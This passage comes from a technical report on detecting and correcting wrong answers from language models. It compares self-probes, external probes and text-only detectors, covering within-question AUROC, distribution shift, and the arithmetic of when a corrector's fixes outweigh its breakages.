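For each base model, they trained logistic regression probes on its own hidden states, on those of the other two models, and on those of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for tasks such as search. The probes used the hidden states at the last token of the question, taken from every fifth layer, to predict whether the base model would answer correctly. The researchers then subtracted the best external probe's AUROC from the self-probe's.

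On the full test sets, there was little or no difference between self-probes and external probes. In maths, external probes matched the self-probes for all three models. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe did better, by about 0.02. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models, so its lead probably reflects a better representation of the questions. Even the embedding model, which never answers questions, came close to the self-probes on factual questions and matched them in maths.

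#### Why agreement hides the effect

Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. That much agreement can hide a real difference between the probes. Suppose the firm's model, A, and another model, B, answer 100 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

If B's hidden states perfectly predict whether B will be right but contain nothing specific to A, an external probe can use B's success to predict A's, with an AUROC of 0.80 on the 100 questions. On the 20 questions where the models disagree, B is wrong whenever A is right, so the probe ranks every pair backwards and its AUROC is 0.

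Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes again on only the questions where the models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because there A is right exactly when B is wrong. A retrained probe on B's hidden states could learn to predict whether B is right and reverse the prediction. In the example, this would give an AUROC of 1 with no private information about A.

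On these questions the self-probes did lead in factual recall. The figures below are averages over layers, from a version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another external source:

| Base model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

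Seven of the nine leads on factual questions are statistically significant, and all nine were significant before the larger model was added to the comparison. At the best layer these leads were larger, from 0.030 to 0.081. Qwen-3-32B's self-probe had a similar lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka. In maths the self-probes had no consistent lead. On GSM1K the external probes did better at the best layer for all three smaller models, by 0.09 to 0.145, though each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those questions.

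The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%. That is a share of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score:

(self − external) / (1 − external)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the external probe's score and a perfect 1.0, so the external probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation gives scores between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 for the self-probes in all nine factual combinations. They beat the external probes but were hardly better than guessing on these questions.

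#### Where the lead comes from

The lead on factual questions was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about 25–40% of the way through the network, and then grew. This is consistent with information about whether the model has retrieved a fact building up gradually in the hidden state. In maths, no depth gave a consistent lead, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which is accessible to any model.

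Much of what the probes detect is simpler than whether the model retrieved the answer. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. The mention of a little-known person is often enough to predict that the model will fail.

The lead might also arise because models disagree on harder questions, which could happen to favour self-probes. Ashuach and colleagues reply that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes lost more. But the example with models A and B shows another reason for that loss, which is that external probes learn to rely on a second model's success, and this is misleading on every question in the subset. The result still supports the existence of private information, because B's hidden states can mislead the probe in this way only if they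 contain information about B's own results beyond general difficulty. But the size of the lead probably overstates how much a self-probe adds.

The full test set is the better guide for the firm because users will ask both kinds of question. On that set, a probe that uses only the question gives the firm almost no reason to host the base model.

### Reading the answer as well

These probes read only the question, so they can't show whether hidden states computed during the answer contain private information. Orgad et al. found that probes did best at the tokens that state the answer, but an external model can read those tokens too.

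*Grounding Probes* (2026) had an observer model read answers that other models had written from retrieved documents. Linear probes on the observer's hidden states detected whether the documents supported an answer, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. This task favours an observer because the evidence is in the text it reads. The paper did not train probes on the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers, so it doesn't show how much better, if at all, those probes would have worked.

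In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to detect the exact token where a false passage begins, using either the hidden states of the model that wrote the text or those of a separate observer model. A detector using the observer's hidden states could match or beat one using the writer's, even when the observer was the smaller model. The evidence is limited for the largest writer, Mistral-7B, because its test set contained only 57 such tokens.

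Private information can also reflect something other than correctness. A model usually judges its own answers correctly, so a probe trained on correctness labels may learn the model's judgement instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the two by looking at answers that the model confidently misjudged. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

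### Hard questions and wrong answers

A self-probe may beat an external probe on AUROC and still not help choose between two answers to the same question, because AUROC usually combines that task with the easier one of telling hard questions from easy ones.

Suppose the firm samples ten answers to each of two questions. Nine of the answers to the easy question are right, but only one of the answers to the hard question is. A detector that scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard question 0.1 can't tell right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Yet of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one backwards, for an AUROC of 0.90.

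Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC across questions

λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example it is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and the across-question AUROC is 0.988. Any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the test set has one answer per question, λ is 0 and the test says nothing about choosing between answers.

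Even with several answers per question, λ is usually tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99.05% of right–wrong pairs came from different questions. One confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 among answers to the same question.

Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. With four tokens, the method reached 0.849 overall but only 0.496, about chance, when comparing responses to the same problem. A score based only on each problem's estimated difficulty reached 0.873 on 192,000 responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

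*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a less stark result. Its probe was well above chance within questions, though below its overall AUROC on every dataset. Counting how often an answer appeared among ten samples worked about as well and requires only black-box access.

The right score to use depends on how the corrector works. If the firm generates one answer per question and withholds the doubtful ones, the across-question AUROC is the right measure, because recognising hard questions is useful. If the corrector samples several answers to each question and picks the best, only the within-question AUROC matters.

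#### A looped model

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, measured both for Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". The probe read the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer.

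On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question, such as its length and number of required reasoning steps, to the comparison. These facts and the token probabilities together scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining all of them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. The comparison slightly favored the simple features, because one of them was which option is correct.

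The probe also worked when comparing responses to the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response, it ranked the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the simple features. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both responses in a pair.

The timing of the answer explains much of the probe's performance. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the answer usually appeared earlier in the wrong response than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs with this pattern correctly and only 52% of the rest, so it seems to detect responses that will give an answer too hastily.

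On the same 73 pairs, a simple classifier that counted words and character sequences in the prompt and those 48 tokens was right 75% of the time, and a fine-tuned text model was right 72%. The hidden states did contain information about the particular response, but a black-box detector could get about as much from the text. The probe's within-question score was 53% on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

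### Models explaining themselves

There is better evidence for private information about how a model behaves than about whether it is right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked models to make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain it. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the second model's remaining error the explanation removed:

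gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

They then replaced the model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. In all five model families, the model's own explanations helped more, with gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for the substitutes. The difference within each family was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

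Some of the lead could come from written reasoning that only the original model had seen. The Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning, still had a lead of 1.7 points, so that can't be the whole explanation.

This doesn't contradict the results from Xiao and colleagues, because the two studies involve predicting different things. A model may accurately explain why it chose 1987 even if it can't detect that the date is wrong. Because the explanations are text, a black-box detector could also use any private information they contain. However, between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predicting model got the next case wrong.

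### A test the firm can run

The published results vary too much between models and tasks for the firm to rely on any of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes on the hidden state just before the answer with classifiers that used only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy on Kazei's own set of questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, they added 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from TriviaQA and another factual dataset. Without an external probe, though, it is unclear how much of Llama's gain came from information available only in its internals.

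If the firm can host its base model, it can settle the matter with three detectors:

| Detector | What it reads | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | length and wording of the question and answer | text |
| External probe | another open-weight model's hidden states for the same question and answer | text |
| Self-probe | the base model's hidden states at the same point in the text | internal |

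All three should train on the same answers and use the same split by question. The external model should be at least as strong as the base model, since a weak one would make the self-probe look better than it is. The firm should again use the validation questions to choose layers.

Combining the detectors is also useful for testing whether the self-probe adds anything to the other two. Kirin found that compressing 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of text features left the text features with about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined detector behaved as if they were missing. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the text features avoids this problem.

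The firm then computes each detector's AUROC across questions and within them. The within-question score can only be computed on questions with both right and wrong answers, which are scarce when the base model is good. Kirin sampled four responses to each of 2,000 GSM8K problems and found only 93 problems with both. The looped model's score of 74% came from 43 questions and was uncertain by about ten points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many questions, or about 170. At the rate Kirin found on GSM8K, that means sampling answers to more than 3,600 problems. The firm should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

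If the external probe matches the self-probe on both scores, the firm can build its detector outside the base model. If the self-probe does better only across questions, a stronger external model might close the gap, so the firm should try one before committing to internals. If the self-probe beats both the external probe and the text features within questions, that is the strongest reason to use the base model's hidden states, especially if the corrector will choose among several answers.

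## Testing detectors on new data

A detector's published AUROC usually comes from testing it on questions similar to its training questions, but the firm's users may ask different kinds of questions. Under this distribution shift, the base model stays the same, but the subject and length of the questions and the share of wrong answers can change.

Some data is harder for every detector, so a lower score on new questions doesn't prove that a detector generalizes poorly. The fair comparison is with a detector trained on the new kind of data. The base model's raw confidence is also a useful baseline, because it needs no training and so can't have learned a pattern that holds only in the old data.

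### How a detector learns the wrong pattern

A detector will use anything that tends to accompany errors in its training data, such as the topic, the length of the answer or the difficulty of the question. The test set normally comes from the same source, so these patterns raise the test score too.

Dubanowska and colleagues found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (JSON). Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. The researchers built a detector that flags every business description and nothing else, and it had an AUROC of 0.712.

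The paper's figures imply a test set of 450 responses, 150 per task. Of the 226 wrong responses, 123 (54%) are business descriptions, compared with only 27 (12%) of the 224 right ones. For a detector that only flags or doesn't flag, AUROC is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of right answers it leaves alone:

(0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71

ReDeEP, a leading detector, estimates how much the model relied on the retrieved text and how much on its own stored knowledge. It scored 0.732 on the same data. On the separate tasks, it scored 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions, the last of which is worse than guessing. SAPLMA, a trained probe, scored 0.704 overall, slightly below the rule that uses only the task.

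A detector can learn this shortcut very easily from hidden states. A logistic regression on the last token's hidden state recognised the JSON task perfectly. A text-only detector could learn it just as easily, because the JSON is in the prompt.

### Code in a new language or on a new benchmark

Campos and colleagues tested detectors under two controlled changes in the data. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote the programs and then judged them. First, the researchers trained each detector on programs in one language and tested it on programs in another, using 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. Second, they trained on LiveCodeBench's algorithmic puzzles and tested on BigCodeBench's practical tasks, which call software libraries, and then did the reverse. No problem appeared in both training and testing. They chose each detector's layer without looking at the new data and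 averaged the results over three splits of the problems.

The comparison covered six predictors: raw confidence, EigenScore, a linear probe on the full hidden state, LAT, counterfactual simulation, and the value probe. The last two are causal methods and use only the six directions that control the verdict. For each of many problems, LAT (Linear Artificial Tomography) subtracts the hidden state of a failing program from that of a passing program. It then finds the main direction of these differences and scores a new program by its position along that direction.

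#### Whether to trust the model's verdict

The first task was to predict whether the model's "Yes" or "No" about a program was right. LAT and EigenScore don't apply to this task. These are the AUROCs for a change of language, averaged over all the pairs:

| Detector | Qwen3-Coder: same language | Qwen3-Coder: new language | gpt-oss: same language | gpt-oss: new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
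| Linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods lost 0.03 and the ordinary probe lost 0.09, which left the probe only slightly ahead of confidence. The ordinary probe's score fell most when it moved from C++ (0.874) to Python (0.636). The value probe beat the best non-causal method for each language pair by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063) and was ahead in all three splits. Using a small number of directions doesn't explain this by itself, because random sets of six directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61.

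The result did not replicate on gpt-oss. The scores of all its trained detectors fell by 0.07 to 0.12, and neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

A change of benchmark did more damage:

| Detector | BigCodeBench: trained there | BigCodeBench: trained on LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench: trained there | LiveCodeBench: trained on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
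| Qwen3-Coder: confidence | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder: linear probe | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.699 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder: counterfactual simulation | 0.560 | 0.453 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-Coder: value probe | 0.579 | 0.485 | 0.740 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss: confidence | 0.597 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss: linear probe | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.829 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss: counterfactual simulation | 0.601 | 0.572 | 0.779 | 0.556 |
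| gpt-oss: value probe | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.695 | 0.605 |

(Confidence varies slightly between columns because the researchers tuned its one setting, a temperature, on the training benchmark.)

All the Qwen3-Coder detectors trained on LiveCodeBench did worse than chance on BigCodeBench, where plain confidence scored 0.552. When trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the causal methods did about as well as confidence, and the ordinary probe was near chance. For gpt-oss, no method scored above 0.61 on a new benchmark.

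The gpt-oss probe may have learned little more than to treat the model's "Yes" as right and its "No" as wrong, which would explain its fall from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss is far too strict about its own programs. In the one split for which the paper reports how often the programs pass and how often the model approves them, its "Yes" is right about 89% of the time and its "No" only 27%, so this rule would score about 0.81. On BigCodeBench, "Yes" is right about 59% of the time and "No" 64%, so the same rule would score about 0.47.

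The rule also does well when only the language changes. For gpt-oss it would average about 0.70 over the three languages, as good as any of the detectors, and it needs only the text of the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, the best rule of this kind would average about 0.62, so the causal methods' 0.728 reflects more than the verdict itself.

#### Whether the program works

The second task was to predict whether the program passes its tests, whatever the model's verdict. When the language changed, the AUROCs were:

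| Detector | Qwen3-Coder: same language | Qwen3-Coder: new language | gpt-oss: same language | gpt-oss: new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The causal methods had no significant advantage over the best alternative here. For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods and LAT still scored about 0.05 higher than confidence. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe scored 0.16 higher than confidence in the same language, but this advantage disappeared in a new language.

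Campos and colleagues conclude that program correctness transfers between benchmarks better than verdict correctness does. Qwen3-Coder's probe scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench after training on LiveCodeBench, only 0.03 below a probe trained on BigCodeBench. After training on BigCodeBench, it scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, 0.15 below a probe trained on LiveCodeBench. But confidence, which needs no labels, scored 0.650 on BigCodeBench and 0.815 on LiveCodeBench, and no trained detector beat it by more than 0.01 on a new benchmark for either model.

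#### Choosing among programs for the same problem

Most of the signal that carried over to new data reflected the problem rather than the individual program. In a new language, every method's AUROC for program correctness was between 0.58 and 0.64 among programs for the same problem, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs. For verdicts, the trained detectors' within-problem AUROC was about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder and between 0.58 and 0.65 for gpt-oss.

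A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, scored 0.891 in the language it trained on. The probe that read the finished program during judging scored 0.886. The program mattered more for gpt-oss, where probes scored 0.720 before the code and 0.851 after it. The gpt-oss probe could compare programs for the same problem fairly well, at 0.772, but this fell to 0.609 in a new language.

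These detectors could therefore help a firm decide which problems need testing, but they are poor at picking the best of ten programs. EigenScore, which scores whole problems, was no more dependable. At predicting whether at least half of a problem's programs would pass, it scored 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder. For gpt-oss, the scores were 0.660 and 0.518. EigenScore needs no training, so it can't lose accuracy by training on the wrong data, but that is little help where it scores near chance.

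### Question answering

#### Near-chance results

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with Llama-2-7B as the base model. The score of a logistic regression on hidden states fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD. On SQuAD, SAPLMA scored 0.552, ReDeEP 0.516 and a random forest 0.503. They conclude that these methods are unlikely to generalise to unseen data.

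The experiment is less decisive than it looks from those numbers. The 0.795 came partly from recognising the JSON task, which SQuAD doesn't contain. On each task separately, the logistic regression had scored only 0.64 to 0.69. The labels also came from different sources, since people marked the errors in RAGTruth and Llama-3-70B judged the SQuAD answers. The researchers also trained detectors on one of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested them on another. There the logistic regression scored 0.45 to 0.56 on the new task, but it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on. Much of the evidence therefore comes from detectors that were already weak on familiar data.

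Even a detector with no trained weights can depend on the data used to tune its settings. ReDeEP, for example, scored 0.50 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned on RAGTruth, compared with 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly itself.

#### Follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues report much better transfer for QueRE, the detector that asks the base model about 50 extra questions. They trained it on SQuAD and tested it on Natural Questions, then reversed the two, with LLaMA3-70B as the base model:

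| Detector | Access | SQuAD to Natural Questions | Natural Questions to SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueRE | token probabilities | 0.896 | 0.793 |
| Agreement among ten samples | text | 0.833 | 0.753 |
| One question about confidence | token probabilities | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| Linear probe | hidden states | 0.490 | 0.497 |

QueRE had scored 0.95 on Natural Questions and 0.89 on SQuAD when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, so switching to a different dataset lowered its scores by 0.05 and 0.10. The probe's score fell from 0.71 on both datasets to chance.

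This compares the methods directly under the same change of data, but the probe was the weak, untuned one from the earlier tests. QueRE's advantage over simpler methods also varied. On SQuAD, QueRE was only 0.01 better than a single question about the model's confidence.

#### Correctness models

The main evidence on how text-only detectors perform on new data comes from Xiao and colleagues. Their pooled correctness model, trained on MMLU, scored 0.896 on TriviaQA, while a correctness model trained on TriviaQA itself scored 0.895. The comparison slightly favors the first model, because it learned from eight base models' answers and the second learned from only one's. Pooling alone added about 0.03 on TriviaQA, so it could have offset a small loss from the change of dataset.

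The MMLU model's probabilities transferred much less well, but the recalibration described earlier, on 5% of the TriviaQA data, cut its ECE from 0.105 to 0.031, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on TriviaQA. With a threshold of 0.5, the MMLU model at first judged 82.8% of answers correctly, about the same as P(True) at 82.7%. Recalibration raised this to 84.4%, matching the model trained on TriviaQA.

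A ranking can survive when probabilities don't because the base model's overall accuracy may have changed. Suppose right answers still look like the old right answers to the detector, and wrong ones like the old wrong ones, but the mix is different. The detector's odds then need one correction:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio of right to wrong answers) / (old ratio)

If the base model was right 80% of the time in the training data (4 to 1) and is right 60% of the time now (1.5 to 1), the detector should multiply its odds that an answer is right by 0.375. An answer that it rated 90% likely to be right, or 9 to 1, should now get 3.4 to 1, or 77%. A rating of 80% should become 60%. All the probabilities fall, but their order stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

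Real shifts are rarely this simple, and recalibration methods can fit more complicated curves, but they can't fix a poor ranking of answers. If a probe's AUROC has fallen to 0.48, recalibration will at best give every answer roughly the same probability.

### All access levels on the same tasks

The *OpenHalDet* benchmark of Li and colleagues compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, maths, code and tool use. All the detectors score the same answers against the same labels. These are the AUROCs of the best detector at each level of access, averaged over the datasets:

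| Base model | Text only | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The best hidden-state detectors scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the best token-probability detectors, but the average detector gained much less from deeper access. For Llama-3.2-3B, the three groups averaged 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659.

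The benchmark doesn't test detectors on new datasets, because each trained detector learns from 60% of a dataset and is tested on another part of the same one. It also gives hidden-state detectors an advantage unrelated to their access to the model's internals, because the best of them were trained on labelled answers, while none of the text-only or token-probability methods were trained. EigenScore, which uses hidden states without labels, averaged 0.61 to 0.65, below the best text-only method for all four base models. A trained correctness model might have closed some of the gap, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

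A lead of 0.04 to 0.07 is also smaller than the 0.09 to 0.17 that Campos and colleagues' linear probes lost when the programming language changed. Such a lead may not last when a firm gets new kinds of questions.

### Whether the size of the shift explains the results

A larger change in the data might be expected to do more damage. The results only partly fit:

| Change in the data | Detector | Trained on the new data | Trained on the old data |
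|---|---|---|---|
| New programming language | Qwen3-Coder's probe, for programs | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder's probe, for programs | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder's probe, for verdicts | 0.639 | 0.480 |
| SQuAD to Natural Questions | LLaMA3-70B's probe | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| SQuAD to Natural Questions | QueRE | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| MMLU to TriviaQA | Correctness model | 0.895 | 0.896 |

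The probes in the second and third rows had the same base model and the same change of benchmark, but one lost 0.03 and the other 0.16. The probe tested across SQuAD and Natural Questions fell to chance level, even though both datasets consist of short factual questions. The correctness model's ranking held up when it went from multiple-choice exams to open trivia questions, which is arguably a bigger change.

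The signal a detector relies on seems to matter more. A correctness model can often answer the question itself and compare its answer with the base model's, which works as well for trivia as for exams. QueRE relies heavily on the base model's assessment of its own answer. By contrast, a rule such as "distrust this model when it says No" can be excellent on one benchmark and useless on another. The number of weights probably matters too, since a probe with thousands of weights can pick up many accidental patterns from a thousand examples.

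Probes can also differ in how well they transfer. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, feed the last token's hidden states from every layer into a small transformer, which learns which layers to use. They report that this probe remains reliable on prompts from outside its training domains, where it beats both single-layer probes and probes trained to predict semantic entropy. On familiar data its advantage was small. For Llama-7B, it averaged 0.781 over three question-answering tasks, compared with 0.777 for a linear probe on the last layer. If the most useful layer changes with the task, a detector that reads every layer is more likely to find the signal. The research that proposed the causal methods also reported strong transfer on natural-language tasks, but for code this held on only one of the two models and one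 of the two prediction tasks.

None of these studies compares a trained text-only detector with a well-tuned probe on the same change of data. Xiao and colleagues did not test a probe, Sam and colleagues tested a weak one, and Campos and colleagues compared their probes with the model's confidence but not with a correctness model. The evidence suggests that the correctness model transfers better, but it comes from one pair of datasets, both of which mainly test knowledge.

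### Testing on the firm's own data

The firm can run the missing comparison itself if it can sort its graded questions by subject, customer or source. It trains the correctness model and the probe on every group but one, tests both on the left-out group, and repeats this for each group. It should run the same tests on raw confidence and on a detector trained on the left-out group. In one more round, it should leave out the longest inputs, since a detector may fail on lengths it never saw in training.

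The firm should report each group's score separately, as Dubanowska and colleagues recommend for RAGTruth's tasks. A combined score can look good just because the detector has learned that answers to legal questions are wrong more often than answers to trivia. A detector given only the group's name is a useful baseline.

When a new kind of question arrives, the firm needs fresh labels to find out whether the detector still works. At an error rate of 9%, 700 graded answers contain about 63 errors. By a standard formula, that is enough to measure an AUROC near 0.75 to within about 0.07, so the firm could detect a fall to chance but not a drop of 0.03. If the detector still ranks answers well, the firm can use the same 700 answers to recalibrate the probabilities and reset the threshold. If it doesn't, the firm can use raw confidence or agreement among samples while it collects enough labels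 to retrain, provided that they beat the detector on those 700 answers.

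## Correcting what the detector flags

Some of the answers a detector flags are right, so a corrector can fix many errors and still lower accuracy if it changes even more right answers to wrong ones.

### When correction pays

Let e be the base model's error rate. The detector flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the wrong answers and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the right ones. The corrector then fixes a share f of the flagged wrong answers and breaks a share b of the flagged right ones. Accuracy changes by

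net gain = e × TPR × f − (1 − e) × FPR × b

Suppose the detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers. The corrector fixes 60% of the flagged errors and breaks 5% of the flagged right answers. These are the results for 10,000 answers from two base models:

| | Error rate 10% | Error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 160 of 200 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 480 | 96 |
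| Right answers flagged | 900 of 9,000 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Right answers broken | 45 | 49 |
| Net gain | 4.35 points | 0.47 points |
| Break-even b | 53% | 9.8% |

The corrector breaks as many answers as it fixes when b, the share of flagged right answers it breaks, is 480/900 (about 53%) for the first model and 96/980 (about 9.8%) for the second. A corrector that breaks 10% of flagged right answers would add 3.9 points to the first model's accuracy but slightly lower the second's.

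Without a detector, the same corrector would revise every answer. If f and b stayed the same, the first model would gain 1.5 points and the second would lose 3.7. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how fast the requirement for such a corrector rises with the base model's accuracy. To break even at 75% accuracy, it has to fix wrong answers at three times the rate at which it breaks right ones. At 95% accuracy, the required ratio is 19 to 1, so a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 right answers loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

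A detector relaxes this requirement. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use the same formula and derive the condition for a gain:

TPR / FPR > (1 − e) × b / (e × f)

For the model with a 2% error rate, the right-hand side is 4.1. The detector's ratio is 8, which is higher, so correction helps. However, f and b also depend on which answers the detector flags. If it mainly flags answers to very hard questions, f will be lower than in a test on all errors.

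### Measuring fixes and breakages

To estimate f and b, the firm has to grade each answer both before and after correction, because the change in accuracy gives only the difference between fixes and breakages. Reitich reanalyses a published test in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have broken eight right answers and fixed nothing, or broken 17 and fixed all nine errors.

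Both numbers also change with the pair of models. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by a Mistral model for each of 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve them again. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 errors and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

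Some apparent corrections are only changes of format. If the grader can't find an answer in the first response, it marks the response wrong, so a second response that states the answer clearly counts as a correction. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from those where the grader could extract an answer from both responses. On two very large models, asking for a revision changed accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the net change among cases with two extractable answers was zero in all five tests. A firm that sees such a gain should fix its output format or its grader first.

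### Why a flag does not supply the right answer

A flag rules out one answer. What remains depends on what the model knows. If the model gave the answer y a probability of p(y), then learning that y is wrong changes the probability of any other answer y′ to

p(y′) / (1 − p(y))

In the museum example, the model gave 1987 a probability of 0.55 and 1986 a probability of 0.40. Ruling out 1987 raises the probability of 1986 to 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, so the flag is nearly enough to correct the answer. But if the model had given 1987 a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest over a dozen other years, ruling out 1987 would leave no clear replacement.

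Tao, Friedland and colleagues (*Reflection or Re-Generation?*, 2026) measured how much a perfect flag helps. They told five models whether their answers to four-option maths questions were right, without revealing the right option. A model that drops its first answer and guesses at random among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors.

| Model | Errors fixed after a perfect flag |
|---|---|
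| Llama-3.1-405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

Two models did worse than guessing, presumably because they kept repeating their first answer or switched to another plausible wrong one. These models are now old, and the stronger ones did better. The experiment also had no cases where a model was told that a right answer was wrong. A real detector's false alarms would create such cases, so the experiment can't be used to estimate b for a real detector.

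A model can also detect a smaller share of its errors than another model does and still fix a larger share. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and fixed 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. The most accurate model in the study, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, fixed the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%. A better model has already answered the easier questions correctly, leaving harder ones to correct, so f may fall along with e.

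### Asking the model to revise

The simplest corrector is a prompt that asks the base model to reconsider its answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on 29 open-weight models, using questions on reading comprehension (BoolQ), school maths (GSM8K) and causal inference (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

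Some gains were very large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, although the model also changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But 17.4% is suspiciously low for this model on school maths, and the first prompt may have left it too little room to work through the problem or state its answer clearly.

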